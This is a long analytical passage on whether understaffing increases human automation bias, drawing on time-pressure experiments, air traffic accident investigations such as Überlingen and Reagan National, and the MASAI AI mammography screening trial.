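Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which controllers would share decisions with pilots. An automated aid warned them of conflicts, in which aircraft are on course to pass too close together. Controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was unreliable they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they worked without it.

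A single conflict cannot establish how often controllers would miss the aid's failures. The experiment also compared work with and without an aid, not a busy shift with a quiet one. But it shows that the problem isn't confined to students, and that an aid can reduce a professional's workload and still leave them worse off when it fails.

Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers detect 90 per cent of conflicts unaided, 98 per cent when the aid works and 60 per cent when it fails. If the aid fails in a fraction p of cases, they do better with it when

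**0.98(1 − p) + 0.60p > 0.90, so p < 21%**

If overload cuts unaided detection to 80 per cent and detection during the aid's failures to 40 per cent, but leaves detection at 98 per cent when the aid works, the aid is worth having at any failure rate below 31 per cent. Overload therefore makes a less reliable aid acceptable, even though it also makes each failure more dangerous.

A more recent study, *Trustworthy AI* (2025), examined how UK controllers decide which tools to trust. It found that trust between people is still critically important to the work, even though controllers' tools now include decision support for detecting conflicts. A controller who doubts an alert may be able to ask a colleague, but a short-staffed shift has fewer colleagues to ask. *Trustworthy AI* is a field study, so it cannot show how many more errors controllers would miss as a result. Having a second person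 also doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

### A few seconds to decide

Other experiments give people one task and vary how long they have to do it. This makes workload easy to control, but changing the time per image by a few seconds is only a crude approximation of understaffing.

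Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants saw most of each image through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of the bag they had inspected. Accuracy was 90.4 per cent for people given ten seconds per bag and 83.7 per cent for those given five. Under the shorter limit, missed weapons rose more than false alarms. Some of the extra misses may have come from people running out of time, because the researchers counted no response as "no threat".

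For half the bags, participants had an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time. With the aid, they searched less before declaring a bag safe, but the researchers found no sign that time pressure increased this dependence. Accuracy was slightly lower with the aid (86.3 per cent) than without it (88.3 per cent).

Participants might have done better to rely on the aid more when they were rushed. On a measure similar to d′ of how well someone tells dangerous bags from safe ones, the aid alone scored 2.59. Participants scored 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five, averaged over bags with and without the aid, so they had good reason to trust themselves over the aid with ten seconds but less with five. Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found more reliance under pressure because they set much harsher time limits, which may have forced people to rely on the aid.

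Time pressure did change how people used a more accurate system in a face-matching test. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether the photos showed the same person, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

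| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which participants changed their answer | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Final accuracy | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Fall in accuracy from first to final answer when the system was wrong | 44.4% | 45.3% | 31.1% |

The top row is the evidence for greater reliance, but it could also reflect the greater number of mistakes hurried participants made in their first answers. An accurate system would then contradict them more often and give them more occasions to change. The system's advice improved accuracy at every speed, and by more at two seconds than at ten. An earlier version that Hua and colleagues ran with different faces showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant, perhaps because the faces were too easy to match.

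The bottom row matters most for the shortage account. Participants changed a larger share of their correct answers to match the system's mistakes when they had less time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two such mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Time pressure did significantly lower accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong, when first and final answers were analysed together. Hurried participants were less able to correct the system because they had not seen the faces as well, whether or not they also deferred to it more.

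All the participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of the system's output. The system alone scored 92.3 per cent, at least 12 points more than they achieved with its help. But they would then have caught none of its errors, and catching errors is the usual reason for keeping a person in the process.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clearer evidence of deference in a pathology experiment with 28 participants. It measured the weight they gave to AI advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. Time pressure raised the average weight from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but statistically significant increase. At these weights, a participant whose own estimate was 40 and who saw an AI estimate of 60 would revise hers to 49.6 without time pressure and 50.8 with it. The average does not show whether participants moved further towards good advice or bad advice.

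Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* reports a more encouraging result from a medical search task, in which participants searched simulated images for target letters. According to Hua and colleagues, a highly reliable aid offset the harm time pressure did to performance, even though hurried participants with the aid searched less of each image. Searching less can therefore be a sensible use of scarce time if the aid is good, though it leaves people less likely to notice when the aid is wrong.

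Other evidence suggests that time pressure can reduce reliance on AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support for emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's advice when they had more time. Perhaps they needed the time to consider the advice, and under severe pressure, ignoring a tool can be quicker than reading its output.

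Researchers nevertheless sometimes treat the link between pressure and reliance as settled. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, states that high cognitive load "paradoxically increases reliance on AI outputs". *Offloading Score* (2026) describes the evidence that time pressure increases reliance as "robust", and includes Hua and colleagues' experiment in that evidence. The paper also reports an experiment to validate a new measure of reliance, in which 20 people had one hour for a programming task and another 20 had four hours. The one-hour group was expected to score higher. This is a reasonable way to test the measure if the link is already known, but it is weak evidence for the link, because a failure to find the expected difference would have cast doubt on the measure instead.

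### Professionals given wrong medical advice

The most striking figures on deference come from an experiment that did not vary workload. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results.

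| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column, so the fall is not entirely due to bad advice. The suggestions also did not come from a real AI system, and one that was wrong on 30 per cent of mammograms would be unlikely to stay in use. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the right rating.

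Average accuracy could hide this difference. Suppose a tool is wrong on 2 per cent of mammograms and radiologists respond to it as they did in the experiment. The very experienced group would rate 81.6 per cent of mammograms correctly and the inexperienced group 78.5 per cent, a gap of only about three points. But the tool would be wrong on 20 of every thousand mammograms, and the very experienced group would fail to correct about 11 of those errors, compared with about 16 for the inexperienced group. A department that loses its senior radiologists and replaces them with junior ones could therefore lose much of its protection against the tool's errors without a large fall in measured accuracy.

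Newer studies mostly agree. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care doctors and medical students on ear infections. It used an index of automation bias in which values above 1 mean that the AI misled people towards the wrong diagnosis. The index was 1.4 for students and fell steadily with experience, to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years of practice. The AI's advice did more good than harm in every group. This AI was also fictitious, but *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which doctors used a state-of-the-art language model and showed significant automation bias when it was wrong.

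Some of this deference may have little to do with automation. Shin cites an experiment in which doctors who received inaccurate advice on chest X-rays performed about 40 per cent worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the researchers attributed the advice to an AI or a human colleague. A tired colleague's wrong opinion may therefore do as much harm per case as an AI tool's. This strengthens the argument for comparing an AI tool with the advice people would otherwise get.

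These experiments varied the advice and compared people with different levels of experience. They show that qualified professionals often follow wrong advice, but they do not show that the same professionals would follow it more often on a short-staffed shift.

### Independent judgement, explanations and extra time

One possible remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the tool's answer. Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested this in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, giving participants 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect luggage images. In the experiment that showed the advice first, time pressure reduced performance with or without the aid. In the experiment that showed it after participants had inspected the bag, time pressure reduced performance only for those working without an aid.

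This is more hopeful than Siddique's model, in which independent work gave little protection once management had cut the engineer's time. But Rieger and Manzey measured overall performance, which can improve because people accept more of the aid's correct answers. In both experiments, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Participants also saw the advice first in one experiment and afterwards in the other, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the result.

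Hua and colleagues always asked participants for an answer before showing them the system's, but participants still abandoned many correct answers. From the published counts, they switched about half the time when the system rightly contradicted them and perhaps two times in five when it wrongly did, so they were only slightly better than indiscriminate. They switched most often when they had been guessing and least often when they felt certain. Hua and colleagues point to studies that statistically combined the independent answers of people and algorithms and achieved better accuracy than either alone.

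Such arrangements require a person to examine every case. If a reviewer has time to check only half of a tool's outputs, she cannot form an independent view of all of them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes another experiment, in which people under time pressure responded faster and with similar accuracy when they saw the AI's recommendation before making a decision. The time saved will appeal to a short-staffed service, and average accuracy may be just as good while the tool is working properly. But when the tool isn't working properly, the service will lack an independent opinion to check it against.

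Explanations seem less promising. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's predictions with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and did not improve accuracy. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower. A busy reviewer would then check fewer outputs and be worse at telling which to reject.

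Giving people more time is the remedy closest to hiring more staff. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated for longer were better at rejecting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. The researchers did not assign the decision times, so people may have taken longer over cases they already found doubtful or difficult. If longer deliberation caused both effects, the value of extra time depends heavily on the tool's accuracy. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. If extra deliberation helps reviewers catch another 20 per cent of those errors, it prevents four. If it also leads them to overturn another 1 per cent of the 980 correct outputs, it creates almost ten new errors. The extra time is still worthwhile if a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary correction, as it often is in cancer screening.

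In the 1992 simulation, people stayed alert when the automation's reliability varied, which suggests another approach. Hospitals would not deliberately vary a diagnostic tool's reliability, but planting errors, as Yin and colleagues propose, might have a similar effect. The gauge experiment did not test this.

### From short sessions to understaffed shifts

Laboratory tools fail far more often than most institutions would tolerate, because researchers need enough failures to count.

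| Experiment | How often the tool was wrong | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge monitoring | 12.5% or 44% of faults | Two hours, in four sessions |
| Luggage screening, 2021 | 15% of bags | About an hour |
| Face matching | 7.7% of pairs | 22 minutes on average |
| Mammogram ratings, 2023 | 30% of the last 40 | 50 mammograms |

A reviewer who checks 30 outputs an hour from a tool with an error rate of 0.1 per cent will see an error about once in 33 hours, or roughly every fourth shift. She may be less vigilant than the participants who saw one every few minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still harm performance with automation that was at least 99 per cent reliable, but they tested nothing above 87.5 per cent. However, the reviewer is experienced in her work, while the volunteers had often learned their task on the morning of the experiment.

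The gauge experiments are good evidence that competing tasks can make people miss an automated system's failures. The luggage and face-matching experiments show that people are less accurate when they have less time to inspect, including when they need to correct a tool. Both findings support the fourth link in the shortage account. The evidence is mixed on whether pressure also makes people defer more to a tool, rather than just making them worse at the task, and the clearest measured effect is small.

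Applying these findings to a control room or hospital requires further assumptions. One is that understaffing gives each person more simultaneous work or less time per case. It may instead lead to longer queues or fewer flights, whereas participants whose images vanished after two seconds could not postpone or turn away cases. Another assumption is that short bursts of pressure have the same effect as months of overtime. The effect of overtime could be worse because of fatigue, or better because people learn which parts of a check they can safely shorten. None of these experiments compared the same qualified staff using the same tool on a full crew and then on a reduced one.

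## Accident investigations involving thin staffing and warning systems

Unlike the experiments, accident investigations examine qualified people working real shifts with too few colleagues. Investigators can often establish to the second who was working, which warnings sounded and what each person did next. The warning systems in the cases below follow fixed rules, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. No machine-learning tool caused any of these accidents, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

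### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona hit a Boeing 757 cargo plane at nearly 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what happened at the Swiss control centre in Zurich, which was responsible for both aircraft.

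The Zurich control centre had once rostered three controllers at night, so that two could work while the third rested. It cut the roster to two because of "the personnel situation". By unofficial custom, one controller took a long break when traffic was light. Controllers kept doing this after the cut, which left one person working instead of two. Managers had known about this for years and tolerated it.

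That night the second controller went to rest at about 21:15 GMT, in a lounge out of earshot. The remaining controller had an assistant who was not qualified to control aircraft. Technicians had just begun reorganising the centre's airspace sectors, which required running the radar in a backup mode without its visual conflict alert. They also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system turned out to have a fault. The controller knew that the backup mode required him to keep aircraft further apart, but he did not know that the visual alert was off.

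Then a delayed Airbus approached the small airport at Friedrichshafen. To guide it, the controller had to move to a second workstation with a different radio frequency and a screen set to a different scale. He spent much of the next few minutes trying to telephone the airport.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 150 | The visual alert would have appeared on both of his screens |
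| 128 | Controllers in Karlsruhe get an alert of their own, then try eleven times to phone Zurich |
| 103 | Last chance to keep the required separation with a normal descent |
| 43 | He tells the Tupolev to descend |
| About 35 | Cockpit systems instruct the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | An audible alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but he is dealing with the Airbus and misses the call |

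The cockpit systems, known as TCAS, coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend. The Tupolev's captain had already begun to descend on the controller's instruction and kept descending, although a co-pilot with no official role on the flight twice pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb.

According to the BFU, the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's late instruction to the Tupolev to descend would also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had not also descended in response to TCAS. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions, and the Tupolev's crew did not consider that the Boeing had probably received the opposite one to theirs. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS but also described air traffic control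 as the basic system for avoiding collisions.

Staffing, equipment and procedure contributed in different ways. Thin staffing is the main reason nobody noticed the conflict in time. Zurich's manual required a controller guiding an approach to give it undivided attention, so handling the late Airbus was enough to require a second controller. The shortage had also reduced refresher courses from two a year to one. Better training might have taught the controller which functions he lost in backup mode, though the courses did not regularly cover this.

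Work on the equipment removed the safeguards that could have made up for the missing colleague. With the visual alert, the controller would have had about 45 seconds to notice the conflict and order a normal descent. But the BFU does not list the missing alert or the telephone outage among the causes. It considered the backup radar safe enough to operate with, on the principle that controllers must be able to work without the alert.

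Procedural failures made a manageable night dangerous. The company's safety unit did not know about the technical work, so nobody assessed the risk of doing it with one controller on duty. A systems manager and a technical expert were in the room and could have helped, but nobody had explained their roles to the controller. Finally, the collision could still have been avoided at a late stage, but the contradictory rules about TCAS prevented this.

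The BFU recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times, and that pilots follow TCAS even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. The staffing recommendation would have addressed the shortage directly, but the TCAS rule would probably have prevented this collision without extra staff.

### Reagan National, 2025

The collision between an Army helicopter and a passenger jet near Reagan National Airport in January 2025 also involved one controller doing two jobs, but not because of a staff shortage. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report in February 2026, a few days after its chairwoman gave Congress the board's full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) describes a wide range of causes,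 including where the FAA had placed a helicopter route.

One controller was handling both the airport's planes and the helicopters passing through, although the tower could have assigned them to separate controllers. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" with ten aircraft some minutes earlier, and about 90 seconds before the collision he had twelve. In the last two minutes, he and the pilots made 29 radio transmissions, or about one every four seconds. The NTSB concluded that combining the positions increased his workload and harmed his performance, that the positions should have been separate at that point, and that a separate helicopter controller might have given the helicopter a better and earlier warning. Its statement of probable cause includes the high workload of the combined positions.

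The tower was below its staffing target, but the board found that this was not why the positions were combined. Enough people were on duty that evening to split them, and the supervisor chose not to. He told investigators that there had been only one helicopter at a time, although there had been five at the earlier peak. He had been working for more than four hours, over two of them as supervisor, and the board thought he was probably less alert as a result. The rules on breaks did not cover supervisors.

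A conflict alert sounded just over 20 seconds before the collision. Within two seconds the controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the jet, though he later recalled spotting the conflict during his own scan. Three seconds later he told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch as he spoke, blocking the key words. The instructor on board then replied that they had the jet in sight, but he was probably looking at a different plane.

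The controller had therefore checked the alert against a second source, which was wrong. The standard response would have been a safety alert giving each crew the other aircraft's position and an action to take. Homendy writes that either crew could then have acted at once to avoid the collision. According to the board, the busy controller asked a simple question instead because a safety alert takes more thought. Workload may therefore have made his response worse, even though it was quick.

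### LaGuardia, 2026

According to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), a regional jet hit a fire truck while landing at LaGuardia at 11.37 p.m. on 22 March. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries.

Press accounts of the NTSB's March briefing and its 23 April preliminary report give more detail. Newsday (2026) reports that traffic was unusually heavy and that the fire trucks were trying to reach another plane that had an emergency. AVweb's *NTSB Prelim* reports that one controller was handling both the ground and runway frequencies because of that emergency. Newsday also reports that another truck tried to call the tower about two minutes before the crash, but a simultaneous transmission obscured its message.

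*ASDE-X Failed To Alert in LaGuardia Runway Collision* (Wilder, 2026) reports that the controller cleared a truck to cross the runway as a jet descended through 100 feet. ASDE-X, which tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground and warns controllers of likely collisions, gave no audible or visual alert, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The truck had no transponder, so the system could not track it reliably. Federal regulators had flagged this gap a year earlier, according to FOD News.

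An alert might not have helped much. A jet on a normal approach loses roughly 700 feet a minute, so at 100 feet it is less than ten seconds from touchdown. Insurance Journal's *NTSB Cites LaGuardia’s Runway Safety System in Collision That Killed 2 Pilots* (2026) reports that the jet touched down about two seconds before the impact. That leaves around ten seconds between the clearance and the collision, and the system could have detected a conflict only partway through that time. The controller saw the danger himself and repeatedly told the truck to stop. By the time its turret operator understood the call was for them, the truck was already on the runway.

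Another warning, the red lights at the runway entrance, did work. The lights stayed on until about three seconds before the collision, when the system turned them off as designed. The truck's crew therefore had a controller's permission to cross while the lights were signaling them not to. As at Überlingen, people followed the controller instead of an automatic system that was right.

The combined positions suggest that the tower had little spare capacity, but these accounts do not show that it was staffed below its own standard. The final report may settle that. According to Wilder, the NTSB expected the report to take 12 to 24 months.

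### JFK, 2023

On 13 January 2023, an American Airlines Boeing 777 crossed a runway at New York's JFK airport without clearance while a Delta Boeing 737 was accelerating along it for take-off. The airport's surface-detection system alerted the tower, a controller cancelled the take-off, and the Delta crew stopped in time. Nobody was hurt.

This warning was usable because the system could track both aircraft and the controller could resolve the conflict with one short instruction to one crew. It also helped that pilots train to abandon a take-off, which is possible as long as the aircraft is slow enough.

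A short delay in a warning can roughly double the distance a jet travels before stopping. For example, a jet at 100 knots that brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops in about 440 metres. If the warning comes five seconds later and the jet meanwhile accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it travels about 910 metres before stopping.

The controller also had little need to check the alert before acting on it. If the alert had been false, stopping the Delta jet would have caused a delay and some brake wear. A busy operator can safely act on an unchecked warning when the recommended action causes little disruption and is unlikely to create a new danger. At Überlingen, telling one aircraft to descend did create a new danger, because the other was about to descend too.

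### Did anyone have time to use or replace the tool?

A warning helps only if there is enough time for someone to notice it, decide what to do and tell the right person, and for the aircraft or vehicle to respond. The warning at JFK left enough time. At Überlingen, the visual alert would have done so had it been available, and a second controller could probably have made up for its absence by watching the screen. The lone controller could not, because he was busy at another workstation and didn't know the alert was missing. Controllers at Karlsruhe had the information and about two minutes to act, but no way to reach him. At Reagan National, the controller had about 20 seconds to act and received a wrong answer from the helicopter crew. At LaGuardia, the best chance of preventing the accident was before the controller gave the clearance, when the controller could still have checked the runway.

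These accidents support only part of the shortage account. They show that a person doing two jobs may be unable to make up for a missing warning, and may respond badly to one that works. But investigators traced the combined jobs to a lack of staff only at Überlingen. Nobody in the three fatal accidents followed a machine's wrong advice, the error that automation bias would be expected to cause. The closest parallel is the Zurich controller, who may have assumed there was no conflict because he got no alert, though the BFU does not say he did. Fully staffed centres use these warning systems too, so the accidents are not evidence that shortages lead institutions to adopt tools.

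### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators know in hindsight which two of the twelve aircraft at Reagan National would collide, but the controller had to watch all twelve. Hindsight also makes it hard to judge how much work is too much. The BFU writes that one controller could generally have handled the three aircraft at Zurich safely, but also that this controller was in no position to carry out all his tasks safely. Both statements can be true, because the telephones and the technicians made that night abnormal, but they support different conclusions about the usual night roster.

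Accident reports can also draw on laboratory experiments. Homendy infers the supervisor's reduced alertness partly from a 1989 experiment in a simulated control room, which found that people took longer to detect complex events after more than 90 minutes on a task. She uses the controller's radio calls to infer where he was looking. Both inferences are reasonable, but an accident report that relies on experiments cannot count as separate confirmation of them.

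The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with shifts that ended safely. If a is the share of accidents that happen on understaffed shifts and s is the share of all shifts that are understaffed, then the risk on an understaffed shift relative to a fully staffed one is:

**[a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [s ÷ (1 − s)]**

If half of all accidents happen on understaffed shifts, the danger of those shifts depends on how common they are. They are 2.3 times as dangerous as other shifts if they make up 30 per cent of the total, equally dangerous at 50 per cent, and less than half as dangerous at 70 per cent. Accident reports can help to estimate the share of accidents that happen on understaffed shifts, but not the share of shifts that are understaffed. Even with both figures, the comparison could mislead, because services often run thin crews at night, when there is less traffic and so less chance of a collision.

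Zurich's controllers had worked alone at night for years before the collision, and the BFU doesn't count the nights that passed safely. It does mention that in May 2001 the same controller, also working alone, let two aircraft get too close. Two near misses had also occurred in the daytime with only one controller on duty. These incidents make the collision look less like a freak event, but the report gives no comparable figures for shifts with two controllers. Counting every conflict alert and matching it to that shift's roster would allow the comparison, and would include the many alerts that, as at JFK, someone acted on in time.

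## Trials of AI in breast cancer screening

Unlike accident reports, trials of breast cancer screening can compare work done with AI to work done without it. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, using AI eliminated most of the second readings. The trial is good evidence that a tool can take over part of a skilled job in a short-staffed profession without letting more errors through, although the radiologists who took part were not obviously short-staffed themselves.

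### The shortage and the second reader

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, puts the UK's shortfall at 2,313 full-time consultants. That is 32 per cent of the number the country needs, up from 29 per cent a year earlier, and the College expects it to reach 40 per cent by 2030. The consultant workforce grew by 4.3 per cent in 2025, while demand for complex scans such as CT and MRI grew by about 9 per cent.

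The College represents radiologists and wants more training places, and its estimate of need assumes that staff work only their contracted hours. But hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on outside firms, overtime and temporary doctors to get scans read, which is hard to explain without a real shortage. Budgets account for some of the shortage. Eleven doctors apply for each first-year training post, and 38 per cent of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025.

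Mammograms take up a lot of specialist time because European programmes normally use double reading. Two radiologists examine each scan and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, and difficult cases go to a consensus meeting. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, this means radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

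AI can replace the second reader, or it can decide which scans need one. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested AI as the second reader. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The study also tried AI as a third reader, which may find more cancers but saves no work. MASAI tested using AI to decide which scans need a second reader.

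### How MASAI assigned the scans

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure for the AI group:

1. The AI system, Transpara 1.7, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of scans at each score.
2. One radiologist read each scan that scored from 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10.
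3. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but had instructions to look at the AI's marks on suspicious areas only after reading the scan themselves.
4. The AI flagged the riskiest 1 per cent or so as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The researchers deliberately encouraged some reliance on the AI by showing radiologists the score first. They hoped that radiologists who knew how likely cancer was would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The danger is that a radiologist who sees a low score expects to find nothing, and no colleague reads the scan after her.

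The radiologists recalled 38.9 per cent of the 655 women whose scans the tool had flagged as extra-high risk, its strongest warning, and overruled it in the other 400 or so cases. Most of the women they did not recall presumably had no cancer, so overruling the tool kept false alarms down.

### Readings saved and cancers found

The trial ran at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out.

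| | Two radiologists | With AI | Two radiologists, per 10,000 women | With AI, per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings | 109,692 | 61,248 | 20,747 | 11,547 |
| Recalls | 1,027 | 1,110 | 194 | 209 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 765 | 772 | 145 | 146 |
| Cancers found | 262 | 338 | 50 | 64 |

Readings fell by 44 per cent and the number of cancers found rose by 29 per cent. The rise in recalls was not statistically significant, and nearly all the extra recalls found a cancer.

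For every 10,000 women in the AI group, 716 had high-risk scans, which two radiologists read. Another 69 had the usual two readers because the AI failed to produce a score. One radiologist read each of the remaining 9,215 scans. These add up to 10,785 readings. The other 760 or so readings seem to come from consensus meetings, which involve two radiologists each. Using AI saved 9,200 readings.

If a reading takes a minute (an invented figure), this saves 153 hours. By the College's estimates, a full-time British consultant spends about 20 hours a week reporting scans, so 153 hours is between seven and eight weeks of one consultant's reporting. The time saved is probably less than 44 per cent, because the AI mostly removed second readings of easy scans and left the difficult ones with two readers. The 15 extra recalls also take staff time.

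The radiologist who reads the low-risk scans still matters, because the AI scores some cancers as low-risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of the AI used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening in Norway. The other 12.9 per cent scored lower, so under MASAI's rules a single radiologist would have had to find them. If the AI had cleared every scan below 10 by itself, it could have missed about one in eight of these cancers. A newer version gave 93.5 per cent a score of 10, which would reduce the share missed to about one in 15.

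### Testing whether cancers were missed

Researchers count interval cancers to check whether screening missed fewer cancers, because finding more at screening does not prove this. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the main outcome of the trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the standard double reading group (1.76 per 1,000).

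MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether screening with AI was worse than screening without it by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20 per cent. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper limit is below 1.20, screening with AI passed the test. The result is compatible with between about six fewer and three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

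The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The press release in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless states that AI reduces them by 12 per cent. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the 12 per cent fall as non-significant.

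MASAI passed partly because the AI group happened to do better. Had the 175 interval cancers split evenly, the upper limit would have been about 1.35 and the trial would have failed its own test. For two equal groups with the same true rate, the number of events needed to bring the expected upper limit down to 1.20 is roughly:

**(2 × 1.96 ÷ ln 1.20)² ≈ 460**

Interval cancers also include some tumours that were invisible at screening or grew afterwards, so not all of them are reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and could see signs of cancer in only 37, or 31 per cent. If that proportion applied in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group would have been visible.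 The margin is therefore less strict than it looks, because an AI arrangement that caused 64 per cent more of these visible cancers to be missed would raise the total number of interval cancers by only 20 per cent.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening may have found some of the other 65 at the next round. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet invaded surrounding tissue, and about half of these were of the highest grade, which is more likely to become dangerous.

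Gommers and colleagues report the trial's other main result, that sensitivity (the share of known cancers that screening caught) was 80.5 per cent in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the standard group. If AI had only caught 11 cancers that would otherwise have appeared between screenings, sensitivity would have been about 77 per cent. The rest of the difference comes from cancers with no counterpart in the standard group within two years. If AI only brought their diagnosis forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening round.

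### Did MASAI test a short-staffed service?

Hernström and colleagues give the shortage of breast radiologists as one reason to replace some human reading with AI. But Sweden has 27 radiologists per 100,000 people and the UK has 10.3, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. These figures cover all radiologists, so Sweden may still lack breast specialists. Even so, a Swedish result is weak evidence about a British department with exhausted staff.

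The trial used 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. In the earlier experiment with wrong suggestions, experienced radiologists were much harder to mislead than inexperienced ones. The radiologists in the trial also knew which group's scans they were reading, because they rolled a die before each session to choose the group. They may have taken extra care with the AI group because they knew they were in a trial.

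However, MASAI has an advantage over the experiments on reliance because it measured the results of the whole arrangement, including any deference to the AI. If radiologists trusted low scores too much, the missed cancers should have shown up in the count of interval cancers, so researchers did not need to know whether each radiologist was checking.

### Evidence from ordinary use

PRAIM, a German study, covered 463,094 women in ordinary screening. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. They also recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. PRAIM is over four times the size of MASAI but was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI and may have used it more often on scans that already looked suspicious.

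A small preference of this kind could produce a large difference. Suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 women have suspicious scans, and that 50 of those women and 70 of the other 19,000 have cancer. Radiologists use the AI on 60 per cent of the suspicious scans and half of the rest. Even if the AI has no effect, the AI group will have 65 cancers among 10,100 women, or 6.4 per 1,000. The other group will have 55 among 9,900, or 5.6 per 1,000.

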